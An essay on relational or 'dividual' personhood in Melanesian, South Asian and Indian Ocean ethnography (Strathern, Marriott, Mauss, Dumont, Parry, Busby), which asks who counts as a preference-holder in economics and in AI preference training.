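# Dividual and relational personhood, and whose preferences count

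## What does it mean to ask whose preferences count?

Relational personhood is the idea that a person consists, at least in part, of ties to other people, such as kinship, gifts, shared food and the things others have done for them. Anthropologists often call such a person a "dividual", in contrast to an individual, who is understood as a bounded, indivisible unit that exists before its relations to others. McKim Marriott gave the word its anthropological meaning in his work on India. It was later applied to Melanesia, the islands north and east of Australia, where Marilyn Strathern gave it its best-known form. In *The Lateral Development of the “Dividual” in Anthropology*, Nakazora (2016) points out that the concept grew from comparing these two regions with each other as well as with the West.

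The idea also matters outside anthropology, in any field that starts from what people prefer. Economists use preferences to explain purchases, voting theorists look for ways to combine them, and AI developers train systems on them. All three groups have to decide who holds the preferences, and they nearly always choose the single human being. If persons in some places are dividuals, they may need to defend that choice, which they seldom do.

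### Organism, self and person

The phrase "a human being" can refer to an organism, a self or a person. The organism is the living body. The self is someone's experience of being someone, with a point of view and a private awareness. The person is what a society recognises as an agent with rights and duties. In most adults in most places, the three coincide and there is no reason to separate them. But a slave, who has a body and an inner life, may not count as a person under the slaveholders' law. Some societies also treat a clan as a person, although it has no body or inner life of its own.

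The claim "these people are not individuals" can be about organisms, selves or persons. It is plainly false of organisms and doubtful of selves. It may well be true of persons, since societies differ in what they recognise as a person, but even then it needs care. Lowe (2025) explains in *Self and Experience* that psychological anthropologists take it for granted that individuality is a social construction, but reject the view that someone is a mere reflection of their culture.

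The French sociologist Marcel Mauss built a 1938 lecture around the distinction between self and person. *The Category of the Person* (Carrithers, Collins and Lukes 1985) includes a new English translation of the lecture, with replies by other scholars. Mauss granted that every human being who ever lived has had a sense of his own body and individuality, but he argued that the concept people form of this self has a history. He began with the Zuni, a Pueblo people of the American Southwest. Each Zuni clan had a limited stock of names, ranked by honour. Some referred to parts of the clan's totem animal, and a name from the right foreleg ranked above one from the left. Whoever bore a name had a set part to play in the life of the clan, which Mauss called a *personnage*, a role or character. In Rome, on his account, the *persona*, originally a mask, became the legal person, a citizen with general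 rights and duties. Christianity added a conscience and an inner life. He argued that the self Europeans now take to be natural emerged from this history only in modern Europe.

Much of this story has not held up. The anthropologist Wendy James, in *Mauss and the Tortoise's Predicament*, objects that Mauss described smooth intellectual progress and left out power, even though labelling someone a non-person, or treating twins as a single person, is an exercise of power over them. She cites the autobiography of Salim Wilson, who was born among the Dinka and captured by slavers as a child, and who plainly had a self even though the law around him denied that he was a person. Other contributors to the 1985 volume found counterexamples to Mauss's sequence. Mark Elvin pointed to radical individualists in ancient China, and Arnaldo Momigliano to Greek biography, a subject Mauss never mentioned.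 James thinks Mauss conflated law and morality. She is willing to accept that older legal systems lacked the modern category of the person, but she denies that people who lived under them lacked a notion of one another as moral agents. This leaves a narrower and more defensible claim than Mauss's, that societies have assigned rights and duties to different units, of which the bounded individual is one.

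Louis Dumont, a French anthropologist who studied India, distinguished two senses of "individual" (quoted at length by the historian and anthropologist Alan Macfarlane in *Louis Dumont and the Origins of Individualism*, 1993). The first is the empirical human being who speaks, thinks and wills, and who exists in every society. The second is an independent moral being, complete even when separated from any group, which Dumont held to be chiefly an idea of the modern West. He took India as his main example of the opposite, which he called holism or hierarchy. By hierarchy he meant the relation between a whole and a part that has its meaning only within that whole, rather than a ladder of ranks. In the West, each human being is supposed to contain the essence of humanity, and for Dumont the ideals of liberty and equality follow directly from that.

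Macfarlane finds Dumont's history unconvincing because Dumont gave inconsistent dates for when the West changed. *From Mandeville to Marx*, for example, puts the shift roughly between 1650 and 1750, while his essay in the 1985 volume traces its beginnings to early Christianity. Tsékénis, in *Exploring the production of knowledge on African realities*, reads the contrast between holistic and individualistic societies as a matter of emphasis: holistic societies have individualistic ideas and practices but rank them lower, and individualistic societies have relational ones that they value less. On this reading, one would not expect to find one country of dividuals and another of individuals. Marriott objected that Dumont's scheme was too rigid to describe the exchange of food, fluids and words he saw between people in India, and the concept of the dividual arose partly from that disagreement.

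### Two kinds of individualism

Macfarlane notes another problem in Dumont, who used "holism" and "individualism" both for types of civilisation and for methods of studying them. In any discussion of preferences, it is just as easy to move from a claim about method to a claim about values without noticing.

Methodological individualism requires social scientists to explain social phenomena as results of individual actions, and to explain those actions by what the actors believed and intended (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Methodological Individualism*). The economist Friedrich von Hayek gave the example of a path through a wood. Each walker takes the easiest way and leaves it slightly easier for the next, until there is a path that nobody planned. Max Weber, the German sociologist who worked out the doctrine, reasoned that an observer can understand an action by grasping its motive,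 and that only individuals have motives.

Weber's rule is weaker than it sounds, because it leaves open where motives come from, and they may be entirely social. Atomism is the stronger view that human psychology can be described completely before considering any society. Thomas Hobbes illustrated it when he asked his readers to imagine men springing from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and without ties to one another. Someone can therefore reject atomism and still accept Weber's rule. But an anthropologist who locates a motive in the relation between two people, and in neither of them alone, disagrees with Weber, because she disputes the premise that only individuals have motives.

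Normative individualism holds that only the interests of individual persons count in the end, so a family, clan or nation matters only through its members. Those interests need not be selfish. A grandmother's wish that her grandchildren do well counts as one of her own interests. The view accepts that people live in families, but it rules out a sacrifice that serves the family name and no living member of the family. Its opposite, normative collectivism, allows that at least some decisions are ultimately justified by appeal to the group.

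Weber himself warned that an individualistic method does not imply individualistic values, and in practice people can hold either without the other. A historian might explain a noble house's survival entirely by its members' marriages and lawsuits, and also believe the house was worth preserving for its own sake. A statistician might predict spending better from the type of household than from anything known about its members, and still think that only the members' welfare counts.

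### Preferences and their holders

In ordinary speech a preference is a liking, but philosophers and economists use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". It is a comparison because it involves two things, while "good" or "desirable" would judge only one. It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, while "X is better than Y" might be true from no one's point of view. The entry allows the agent to be a collective, so the restriction to single human beings comes from the people who apply the concept, not from the concept itself.

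X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y. Theorists usually require a set of preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, it is also true that X ≻ Z. Someone with circular preferences (X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z and Z ≻ X) would pay a little to swap Z for Y, then Y for X, then X for Z, and so end up where she began with less money.

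When a short list of options meets both conditions, numbers can stand in for the ranking. A utility function u assigns a number to each option so that

u(X) > u(Y) exactly when X ≻ Y.

The numbers represent only the order of preferences. Any other numbers in the same order represent the same preferences, so a utility of 10 is not twice a utility of 5, and neither measures pleasure. Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and derived preferences from it, until Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could measure the pleasure and that economists would have to rely on the ranking alone. In 1938, Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference by choice alone, with no reference to mental states. According to the encyclopedia, most economists did not follow him that far. But economists still infer what people prefer from what they choose, a practice they call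 revealed preference.

AI developers have taken over that habit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, people choose the better of two outputs, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this practice to revealed preference theory and calls it "preferentist", a term from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. On that account, the practice assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that fitting a system to preference data is a sound way to make it safe. These assumptions concern what preferences are and what to do with them, but don't specify who holds them.

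A preference-holder is whoever or whatever a model treats as having the preferences it learns or counts. It could be a body, a self, a legal person, a couple or a lineage. The formula for u applies equally to any of these whose ranking is complete and transitive.

### One household, three rankings

Suppose that a wife, her husband and his mother share one sum of savings, enough for one purpose this year. It can pay a nephew's school fees (F), the mother's treatment at a clinic (C) or a repair to the roof (R). Asked separately, they give these rankings:

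| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wife | F | C | R |
| Husband | C | R | F |
| Mother | R | F | C |

Each of the three people has a complete and transitive ranking, so a utility function can represent it. The mother ranks her own treatment last. When she tells someone this, whose preference do they learn?

The preference may simply be the mother's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes partial preferences, which concern one aspect of a decision, from total preferences, which take everything into account. The mother may prefer treatment for the sake of her health but, all things considered, want a sound roof and an educated nephew more. If so, that ranking is her own considered view, and overriding it in her interest would be an insult.

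Or she may be giving the answer that goes with her position. If she thinks a mother in her son's house should ask for nothing, she will put the clinic last however bad her knees or lungs are, and another woman in her place would do the same. This is close to Mauss's *personnage*, a role that outlasts the person who holds it. More worryingly, she may depend on the other two and be afraid of being a burden.

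The husband's list suggests another reading. He puts his mother's treatment first, and she puts it last. The two rankings may belong to a single exchange, in which a son offers and a mother declines, and neither makes full sense without the other. Recording them as two people's separate preferences would then lose something about both. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also argues that people partly form their preferences during an interaction, as well as disclosing them, so a mother who talks to a stranger about clinic fees may be working out her answer as she gives it.

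In every one of these cases, a model would record the mother's ranking as "R, F, C". That ranking affects the result. Majority votes between pairs of options currently go round in a circle, but if she had placed the clinic above the school fees, the clinic would have beaten both alternatives. Under normative individualism, her interests count, but her stated ranking need not reveal them, so the view does not settle how to interpret that ranking. Few philosophers now think that well-being consists in satisfying just any preference.

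This household raises two questions. The first is whether the individual preference-holder is a cultural assumption that economists and AI developers have carried from one part of the world to the rest, or something any workable account of choice needs. The second is how to model the choices that households and wider kin make together, whether to predict them or to help with them. Answering the first question does not settle the second. Someone could conclude that the individual preference-holder is a cultural assumption and still give the mother her own row in the table, since she is the one who will go without the treatment.

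## How are persons made of relations in Strathern's Melanesia?

Marilyn Strathern left Cambridge for Papua New Guinea in 1963, planning to study whether birth order affected people's success at growing cash crops. *In Relation* (Corsín Jiménez, 2019) describes how she soon became more interested in public gift-giving and local disputes, many of which concerned the conduct of wives. She was working around Mount Hagen, in the western highlands, where women joined their husbands' clans at marriage. Her first book, *Women in Between* (1972), described these wives as outsiders to both clans, since they had left one and did not yet fully belong to the other. Annette Weiner, another anthropologist of the region, objected that Strathern had written about women from the men's point of view and had not taken the women's actions seriously. Strathern later said that she conceived her best-known book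 partly as an attempt to rewrite the first.

In that book, *The Gender of the Gift* (1988), Strathern starts by questioning an assumption she finds throughout the anthropology of Melanesia. Anthropologists had explained initiation rites as a way of turning boys into members of society, and gift exchange as a way of holding together people who would otherwise go their own way. Both explanations assume separate individuals whom society must connect and control. Strathern regards the relation between individual and society as a problem in Western thought, and sees no reason to expect that people in Melanesia had been trying to solve it.

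### Taking a single form

Strathern's alternative begins with a person's parentage. A Hagen child is the work of its mother and its father, and it combines their social identities without having either one. Strathern concludes that the relations that produced the child remain present in it, so a single person contains, on a small scale, what a Western reader would call society. She calls such a person "dividual", a word she took from Marriott. But she also wrote that Melanesian persons are "as dividually as they are individually conceived", and much of her argument is about how people pass from one condition to the other.

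A person at rest is a mixture of male and female elements that come from different kin. She is complete, but she can't produce anything, because two people can only exchange gifts or have a child together if they differ. To act, she has to take a single form by setting some of her relations aside. She may keep a relation out of sight for a time, which Strathern calls eclipsing it, or detach it and hand it over, typically as a gift. She then faces her partner as one half of a pair. What they produce comes from both, so it is a mixture again, and the sequence can start over.

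Strathern uses "male" and "female" for conditions that people enter, as well as for kinds of body. She calls a condition cross-sex when it combines the two and same-sex when it is only one of them. When the men of a clan assemble to give pigs to another clan, they are in a same-sex condition. Their ties to wives and mothers are out of view for the day, and once they leave aside what distinguishes them, they appear as one man rather than a crowd. In Strathern's picture, a group and a single person both begin as mixtures and have to work at being one thing, whereas in the usual Western picture, society has to join many separate people into a group.

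In his introduction to the 2022 reprint of Strathern's *Property, Substance and Effect* (1999), Eric Hirsch gives the example of a Hagen dancer who wears a feather plaque on his head, along with shells, plumes and face paint. Strathern reads these ornaments as pieces of other people, because they show the support that got him to the dancing ground. They also show that he has separated himself from his supporters, since he could not otherwise perform in front of anyone. On this reading, the ornaments are versions of persons, though a European would call them his things.

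The Melanesian person is partible, meaning that a relation someone contains can take the form of a pig or a shell, leave that person and become attached to someone else. The recipient then owes something in return.

Roy Wagner, whose earlier work on the Daribi of Papua New Guinea had strongly influenced Strathern, took the idea further in a 1991 essay, later translated into Portuguese as *A pessoa fractal* (2011). A fractal is a shape whose parts repeat the form of the whole, as a branch looks like a small tree. Wagner proposed that personhood in Melanesia works this way. On his account, a clan is a person and so is each of its members, and neither is the basic unit from which the other is built. Hirsch adds that a person in this sense can exist at any scale, and may even be a yam or an ancestor. If Wagner is right, the clan and its members differ only in scale, so it is a mistake to ask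 which of them is the real person.

### A pig with several authors

Strathern's main case is the raising of pigs in Hagen. Men clear and fence the gardens, and women plant and harvest them. Women also feed and tend the pigs. A pig therefore grows on food that the wife planted in ground her husband cleared on his clan's land. Neither can claim to have produced it alone, and Strathern describes such a pig as having multiple authors.

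The husband may then give the pig away in *moka*, the ceremonial exchange in which Hagen men present pigs, shells and nowadays money to partners in other groups, who must later give something in return. A man who does this well gains a "name", meaning public prestige. His wife may share the credit, but she does not get a name of her own.

In 1981 Strathern watched a young man and his father prepare for a moka. They had collected cash from several female relatives and planned to add pigs that the young man's parents had raised together. The young man said that the women were only helping, and that his name and his father's would go into the exchange. His mother later told Strathern that some of the pigs were hers because she had tended them, and that she was going to contribute them separately from her husband, in the name of a younger son. In Strathern's view, mother and son were each picking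 out a different source of the same household's pigs, not making rival claims to property.

When the husband gives a pig in moka, its meaning changes. In the household it was future food and a sign of the couple's care for each other. On the ceremonial ground it counts as the result of his earlier dealings with other men, and the man who receives it sees a debt to repay rather than the months spent feeding the pig. Strathern compares this to a lunar eclipse, in which everyone knows the moon is still there. The husband eclipses his wife's work and also his own work in the garden, since that belongs to the household too.

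The husband still owes his wife for the pig, even if he takes it while she shouts her objections. When live pigs come back through the exchange, he must replace the one he took, and when the chain ends and someone kills the pigs, he must give her pork. Strathern says he can claim sole ownership only against other husbands, not against his wife.

Strathern describes this using the anthropologist Chris Gregory's contrast between gifts and commodities. A sale sets up a relation between two things, such as a pig and a sum of money, and the buyer and seller can then forget each other, whereas a gift sets up a relation between the giver and the recipient. She concludes that nobody in a gift economy can dispose of a thing without becoming further entangled with others, which she calls enchainment.

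### The charge of exploitation

Lisette Josephides, who worked among the Kewa south of Hagen, thought that the talk of gifts hid women's labour. In a passage that Strathern quotes, she calls the series of transactions a "smokescreen". Kewa men, like Hagen men, distinguish pigs that a wife has raised at home from pigs that came in through the husband's exchanges. But pigs change hands so often that, at any given moment, a husband can trace most of them to one of his own deals. His wife has to feed them wherever they came from, and feeding them does not give her a claim. At the pig feast the husband hands out the pork, and the debts are owed to him. A wife who stays with him may enjoy some of the returns, but if she leaves and remarries she loses what she put in.

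Josephides extended the argument to Hagen, where men say that gifts come from gifts and that partners in moka meet as equals. She argued instead that gifts come from pigs, that pigs come from work, and that some men command much more work than others. A man's success is credited to his skill in exchange when it may owe more to the number of his wives and the size of his gardens. Her argument rested on a general claim that people in every society have unequal access to other people's labour, and that this inequality orders power within the society.

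Strathern agrees that men dominate women in Hagen and that moka changes the value of what a household produces, and she does not object to judging Hagen by an outsider's standard. But she disagrees that men *appropriate* women's labour, because nobody can take from a woman what was not already hers. The charge assumes that people own themselves, and therefore own their actions and whatever those actions produce. Strathern traces this reasoning to European arguments about property, and finds it in critics of capitalism as well as in its defenders.

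Daryl Feil, who studied exchange among the Tombema Enga, another highland people, gave a more favourable account of women's position. He held that women there do not lose their labour, because the pigs they raise remain their inalienable property. Strathern thinks he started from the same mistaken premise as Josephides. Graeber, in *Toward an Anthropological Theory of Value*, describes the disagreement as being about who gets to decide what an object means. Marxists imply that its producer should, but people in Hagen do not see an individual producer, because they regard the object as the outcome of a relationship.

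Strathern also denies that Hagen men hide women's work. Everyone acknowledges this work, but she adds that it is not "labour" in the sense the argument requires. A factory can buy an hour of anyone's labour because all workers' labour can be measured in hours. A Hagen wife's care for her husband's pigs has no such measure, and she could not sell it to another man because it exists only as part of her marriage.

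Finally, Strathern compares moka with women's gardens. While the crops are in the ground, the woman who planted them has sole control. She keeps her husband and children away, even though her husband cleared the land. If moka exploits wives, she reasons, then these gardens must exploit husbands.

This comparison is weaker than the rest of her case, because the woman's sole claim lasts only until harvest, when her husband has an undisputed right to eat, while the man's sole claim earns him a name that she cannot win.

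The argument about property is stronger, but it answers only one version of Josephides's charge. Someone could drop the idea that the wife owned the pig and still ask who does the daily work, who decides where the pig goes and who bears the loss if the marriage ends. The Kewa wife who forfeits her share on leaving is worse off than her husband under any theory of ownership. Strathern partly concedes this in discussing Nicholas Modjeska's research on the Duna, another highland people. Modjeska observed that women could get back everything they had produced and still be working within an arrangement that men had made. Strathern agrees that the demands on women follow from what men do. She reports that Hagen women complain about the narrowness of their lives and that they too would like to spend the day travelling and visiting people.

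### Acting with another in mind

Strathern's reply to Josephides rests on an unfamiliar idea of what it is to act. Maurice Leenhardt, a French missionary and ethnographer, had drawn the New Caledonian person as a ring of relationships radiating from an empty space. A Western reader expects to find a self in that space, which forms intentions and then acts on them. Strathern agrees with Leenhardt that no one is there, but thinks he was wrong to suppose that the person has a centre at all.

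Strathern replaces the centre with two positions, the agent and the cause. The agent is whoever does something, and the cause is the person, often somebody else, for whom the agent does it. "An agent is one who acts with another in mind", she writes. When a Hagen woman harvests sweet potatoes for her husband, she is the agent and he is the cause. The harvesting is entirely hers, and nobody else should do it, but she does not originate the act as a Western author originates a book.

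In Strathern's terms, the same human being can be a person when seen through her relations with others and an agent when seen in what she does. On Sabarl, an island off the eastern end of New Guinea, relatives on the father's side support someone with food and gifts throughout life. Valuables later go back to those relatives in that person's name, the last of them at the person's death. Sabarl people call the person an "elbow", the place where wealth that has gone out turns and comes back.

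Strathern warns that the English phrase "on behalf of" sounds too kind for what she means, because the cause may coerce the agent. But she denies that the husband's will simply replaces his wife's. Hagen people locate the mind in the chest, where no one can see it, and judge it by what someone does for others. They say a child's mind is growing when the child begins to recognise its duties. One person cannot put another's mind to use, so a husband who wants his wife's help has to appeal to her mind.

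On Strathern's account, a description of what the mother in the 1981 moka wants is incomplete until it includes the person she has in mind. As the mother of a younger son, she wants the pigs to go in his name. As a wife, she may want to help her husband. She is also a daughter and sister of another clan, and because Hagen men often choose relatives by marriage as moka partners, a pig that leaves her house could end up with her brother. She may want different things in each of these relations without being confused. In everyday English, by contrast, someone who asks what she wants is asking about a wish that starts in her and that she could report.

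An economist could answer that these are only partial preferences, and that what matters is her total preference ranking. Strathern's theory gives a reason to doubt that such a ranking always exists. In her theory, an agent is oriented toward several relationships at once, and what she does takes a single form only when she acts. This is surprisingly close to Samuelson's proposal to define preference by choice alone. But Samuelson needed a person's choices to be consistent, and a woman who acts as a wife today and as a sister tomorrow need not be following a single ranking.

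The theory does not imply that her husband can answer for her. He may be the reason she acts, but he knows her mind no better than anyone else does. She may refuse, do the job badly, or announce that the pigs are for her son.

### A deliberate fiction

In *Response* (1992), a reply to three reviewers, Strathern says that she had tried to imagine what an indigenous "analysis" might look like if the islanders had their own theory of social action. She did not intend a report on how Melanesians think, or a sociological study like *Women in Between*, and she regretted giving one reviewer the impression that she took Melanesians for puppets of their culture. In the book itself, she says that the ideas she describes arise when people consider why something happened or try to make something happen, and are not ground rules behind everything people do.

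The gift economy is a fiction in the same way. Strathern calls it a shorthand, and accepts the word "caricature" from Roger Keesing, one of the reviewers. She admits that the contrast between gifts and commodities is itself Western. She uses it because a writer brought up with private property can hardly describe a place that has none except as lacking something. She described Hagen as if everything there followed the logic of gifts, hoping to show how often earlier anthropologists had described it as if everything followed the logic of commodities. "Melanesia" is also partly her construction. Her questions came from Hagen, and she used the name for a wider range of places whose practices seemed comparable, without claiming that they shared one culture.

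She also admits that the book was not explicit enough about its methods of interpretation, and that she often answered other anthropologists' assertions with mere assertions of her own.

In *A society divided*, Schram complains that later anthropologists turned Strathern's thought experiment into a fact about types of society, with dividuals in traditional places and individuals in the modern West. He prefers to treat the two as ways people can frame what they are doing, and gives an example from Auhelawa, on Normanby Island in Papua New Guinea. Some mourning feasts there follow custom, and visitors from other lineages bring gifts that the hosts must later repay exactly. Others follow a Christian pattern in which everyone shares the food as equals. People told him that in practice every feast is a mix, and guests at the same feast may disagree about which kind it is.

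*The Gender of the Gift* cannot establish that a Hagen woman experiences her wishes as coming from other people, because Strathern did not set out to describe anyone's experience. Even as a fiction, its account has to make more sense of what people in Hagen say and do than rival accounts do, and it does fairly well on the 1981 moka. Someone applying a theory of private ownership would have to decide whether the mother or her husband owned the pigs, though neither of them was asking for a decision.

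### The men behind him

The reviewers' other complaint was about power. Keesing thought Strathern had left out the violence in men's treatment of women and boys, and Margaret Jolly read her as denying that men dominated women at all. This puzzled Strathern, who answered by quoting at length from her own chapter on domination.

Strathern's argument about domination begins from the theory of action. Every act imposes on somebody, because it replaces one relation with another and leaves other people to deal with the result. In that sense, women's acts are as forceful as men's. On this basis alone, "domination" would cover giving a present as well as a beating, but Strathern also identifies an advantage that only men have. A man can join other men in a body that acts as one, and he carries some of its size back into his own house. When he quarrels with his wife, Strathern writes, he has "the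 men at his back", which turns a rule into a punishment and her place in the home into confinement.

She found this hard to put into English. If she wrote that men's exchanges served their wives' domestic concerns, readers would conclude that men had taken over those concerns. If she wrote that women's work served their husbands' exchanges, readers would conclude that women were subservient. She wanted to describe both as work for the other's purposes, but thought that ordinary ideas about men and women would lead readers to misunderstand either statement.

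She was clearer about Hagen itself, where she wrote that domination lies in how individual men "override the particular interests of others by reference to categorical, collective imperatives". Women cannot do this. A husband who wants a pig can say that the clan's name depends on it, while his wife can say that she raised the pig, that he owes her one already, or that she means it for her son. Hers are claims by one person on another, and on the day of a moka they count for less than the clan. In Strathern's theory each person contains other people, but her account of men's power still relies on the wife having interests of her own, which her husband can override.

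## How do persons share substance in South Asian and African ethnography?

McKim Marriott, an American anthropologist who had done fieldwork in a village in northern India, used "dividual" in a 1976 essay, *Hindu Transactions*, in a more physical sense than Strathern later did. In a passage quoted in the blog series *Kula Bodies*, he writes that dividual persons "absorb heterogeneous material influences" to exist. They also give out particles of themselves, which may reproduce something of their nature in the people who receive them. The particles travel in cooked food, bodily fluids, words and gifts. In Marriott's account of India, a bowl of rice is part of the cook because it contains some of the cook's substance, whereas a Hagen pig is part of a person because of the relationships that went into raising it.

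### A body that carries its own rules

Marriott and the historian Ronald Inden called this matter "coded substance". They built the term from the work of David Schneider, a colleague at the University of Chicago, who described in *American Kinship* (1968) two things Americans mean when they call someone a relative. Some relatives share blood, which Americans treat as a natural substance and a tie that nobody can undo. Others are relatives by law and follow a code for conduct, such as the proper way to treat a mother-in-law. Either tie can exist without the other. A woman who gives up a baby for adoption still shares its blood, while the adoptive mother has the duties of a parent but no blood tie.

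Marriott and Inden argued that people in South Asia do not separate a person's body from her code for conduct. Levitt (2011), in *McKim Marriott's Theory of "Coded Substance" as an Explanation of Formulaic Turns*, quotes the passage on Bengali brides from their 1977 essay. Inden and Ralph Nicholas had studied kinship among Bengali Hindus and Muslims, who thought that marriage changes a woman's body and, with it, her inborn code for conduct. An American bride acquires in-laws but remains the same flesh and blood. Marriott and Inden compared the Bengali view with the more familiar observation that many South Asians expect certain foods, sexual relations and ceremonies to alter someone's moral qualities. They concluded that a person's rules of conduct are in the body, and that rules and body change together throughout life. On this view, a person's actions shape her nature as well as result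 from it.

Marriott admitted that his terms were awkward. "Coded substance" joins two words that, if he was right, people in India would never have separated. In *Fluid Signs*, Daniel (1984) notes the further difficulty that Steve Barnett, another anthropologist of India, kept "substance" in Schneider's original sense, while Marriott and Inden gave it a more local one.

Marriott also used the idea against Dumont. Dumont had explained caste by an opposition between purity and pollution, and had separated religious status from power, so that a priest outranks the king who protects him. In his letter *Interpreting Indian Society* (1976), Marriott offered what the subtitle calls a "monistic alternative" to this dualism. In *Hindu Transactions* he proposed a single kind of value, in which vital energy, refined substance and high rank go together. Daniel, a former student of Marriott's, adds that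 *jati*, usually translated as "caste", means a genus, and that people also apply it to animals, plants and metals. In his view, caste is one result of a much more general ranking of substances, and anthropologists who study caste by itself miss the rest of that ranking.

It is hard to tell how many people in India think this way. Levitt describes coded substance as an assumption so basic that nobody states it, so an anthropologist has to infer it from what people say and do about other things. Between 1976 and 1982, scholars of Indian religion held a series of meetings to see whether coded substance fitted ideas about karma, the doctrine that actions shape a person's later lives. The editor of the first volume of papers thought it did, but a reviewer replied that the other papers in the volume contradicted her, because beliefs about karma varied too much. In much of the early Buddhist canon,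 each person's karma is strictly their own, though in a few passages someone can transfer merit to somebody else. Levitt thinks the theory of coded substance fits stories better than philosophy.

Daniel has stronger evidence, because the people he worked with did put the idea into words. In a Tamil village, an elderly man told him how the world began, while neighbours interrupted with corrections. At first God contained all the elements and humours, mixed so evenly that they were indistinguishable. Then the elements began to move, which the man attributed to their "head writing". The humours separated and recombined until every kind of being existed, and even God now has trouble keeping his own humours in balance. Tamils normally use "head writing" for the script that God writes on each person's head at birth, which fixes the course of their life. The old man gave the elements a script too,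 which is very close to the idea of coded substance.

Daniel found villagers trying to do the same in everyday life. Someone choosing a meal, a house or a time to set out on business would ask whether it was compatible with his body, horoscope or state of mind. An economist could record each answer as a preference. But if the man's humours shift, the right meal for him changes, and the economist might call this inconsistent. Berger, in *Theory and ethnography in the modern anthropology of India*, argues that theories of Indian society become less useful when anthropologists stop testing them against fieldwork. By that standard, the old man's story supports Marriott better than texts about karma do, although it comes from one village and one of Marriott's own students.

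### Who eats whose food

If people take in one another's nature, they have reason to be careful about whom they take it from. In *Hindu Transactions*, Marriott sorted groups by how widely they give and how widely they receive. This produced four strategies, which he matched to the four *varnas*, the ranked classes of classical Hindu texts.

| Strategy | Gives to | Receives from | Marriott's main example |
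|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | many | few | Brahmans (priests and scholars) |
| Maximal | many | many | Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors) |
| Minimal | few | few | Vaishyas (merchants and other producers) |
| Pessimal | few | many | Shudras (servants and labourers) |

Brahmans do best on this scheme because they put their own substance into others and take in little of anyone else's, while servants do worst because they take in everyone's. Rulers become powerful by giving and taking a great deal, which leaves them thoroughly mixed. Merchants keep their substance intact by staying out of exchanges. An essay at HereNow4U treats the Tirthankar, a liberated teacher whom Jains worship, as the perfect case of minimal exchange. He gives and receives nothing. His worshippers hope to reach the same condition, but he can't pass it on to them because that would be a transaction.

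Cooked food shows how the scheme works. In much of northern India, people accept food fried in clarified butter from more groups than they accept food boiled in water. Suppose a Brahman family gives boiled rice to its barber. In Marriott's terms, the rice has taken up something of the cook during cooking, so the barber who eats it takes in a little of a higher nature. If the barber's wife sends boiled rice back, the Brahmans refuse it, because eating it would put something of her into them. They may accept the same rice uncooked, since her cooking has not yet affected it. The barber eats boiled food from a landowner's kitchen but refuses it from a sweeper's. Someone could work out most of the village's ranking by recording who accepts food from whom, and Marriott had ranked castes in roughly this way before he had a theory of why it worked.

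The word "strategy" suggests that each group chose its position. A Brahman who refuses the barber's rice is choosing, and his refusal shows that even a dividual person, or a caste of them, can manage what they take in from others. But a sweeper who accepts leftovers from every house may do so because he is hungry. Marriott's tally has the same weakness as revealed preference, because it records what people accepted but not what else they could have had.

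### A gift that must not come back

Whereas the recipient gains from the gift in the rice example, *The Gift, the Indian Gift and the 'Indian Gift'* (Parry 1986) describes a gift that harms whoever accepts it. Brahman priests in Benares, a pilgrimage city on the Ganges, live on *dana*, religious gifts from pilgrims and mourners. These gifts contain the donor's sins, which the priest takes on by accepting them. The priests compare themselves to a sewer. In theory, they can digest the sin by performing the right rituals and passing the gift on, with something added, to another Brahman. But they could never afford to give away more than they receive, and they admit that they do not know the rituals. They therefore expect the sin to build up in them until they rot with leprosy, die early and go to hell.

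Old Hindu texts explain how a giver becomes part of his gift. A man about to give away cattle sleeps in the byre and eats barley and dung, and at the handover he tells the animals that in giving them he gives himself. He must then break the connection completely. He may never take the gift back or accept anything for it, and ideally he gives in secret. Any reward comes to him through karma, probably in another life. High-caste families in northern India treat the gift of a bride the same way. Her relatives keep sending presents to her husband's family for years, and will not accept even a glass of water in his village.

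In Hagen, by contrast, a man gives a pig to get something in return. Mauss thought that people everywhere return gifts because the thing given still contains part of its giver, and he cited Hindu law as evidence. Parry accepts that a Hindu religious gift contains its giver, but points out that this is why it must never return, since it carries away the donor's sins.

Parry's findings cause two problems for Marriott. First, the bride's family gives endlessly and takes nothing, which ought to be the optimal strategy by Marriott's account, yet her in-laws often treat them with contempt, while the Brahmans of Benares take from everybody. Marriott could reasonably answer that sins and good rice have opposite effects, so it matters what a gift contains. But then nobody can infer a group's rank from a count of gifts without already knowing what is in them. Second, most gifts in India are openly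 reciprocal rather than *dana*, and Parry sees little sign that reciprocal gifts contain the giver in any strong sense. Marriott wrote as if substance passed between people in every exchange, but it may pass only in some.

Other specialists on India told Parry that these beliefs were found only in Benares and a few similar places. He answered with similar reports from Gujarat and the far south, and with Gloria Raheja's study of a northern village, where people gave *dana* almost daily to send misfortune away to barbers, sweepers and in-laws as well as to Brahmans. All these donors take great trouble to end a connection, which makes sense only if they expect to be separate from the recipient afterwards.

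### Permeable and partible persons

Cecilia Busby compared the Indian and Melanesian cases directly, after fieldwork in a fishing village in Kerala, in south-west India. *Gender, Exchange and Person in a Fishing Community in Kerala, South India* (Busby 1995) describes the Mukkuvar, a Catholic people whose men fish and whose women sell the catch and control the household's money. The women also arrange credit, which every family needs because income from fishing changes from day to day. Husband and wife exchange fish, money, food, labour and sex, and people say that the two are halves of a whole and have become "one body".

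Busby found that the Mukkuvar see men and women as two different sorts of people, distinguished by the substance of their bodies. A man has no female part that he could set aside or give away. Strathern, by contrast, describes each person as a mixture of male and female that takes a single form in order to act. For the Mukkuvar, marriage can make one body out of two people because each was already entirely male or entirely female.

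Busby uses the same difference to explain whom people marry. The Mukkuvar trace kinship through both men and women, but a link through a man differs in kind from a link through a woman. The children of two brothers are therefore close kin, while the children of a brother and a sister are related in a different way and may marry each other.

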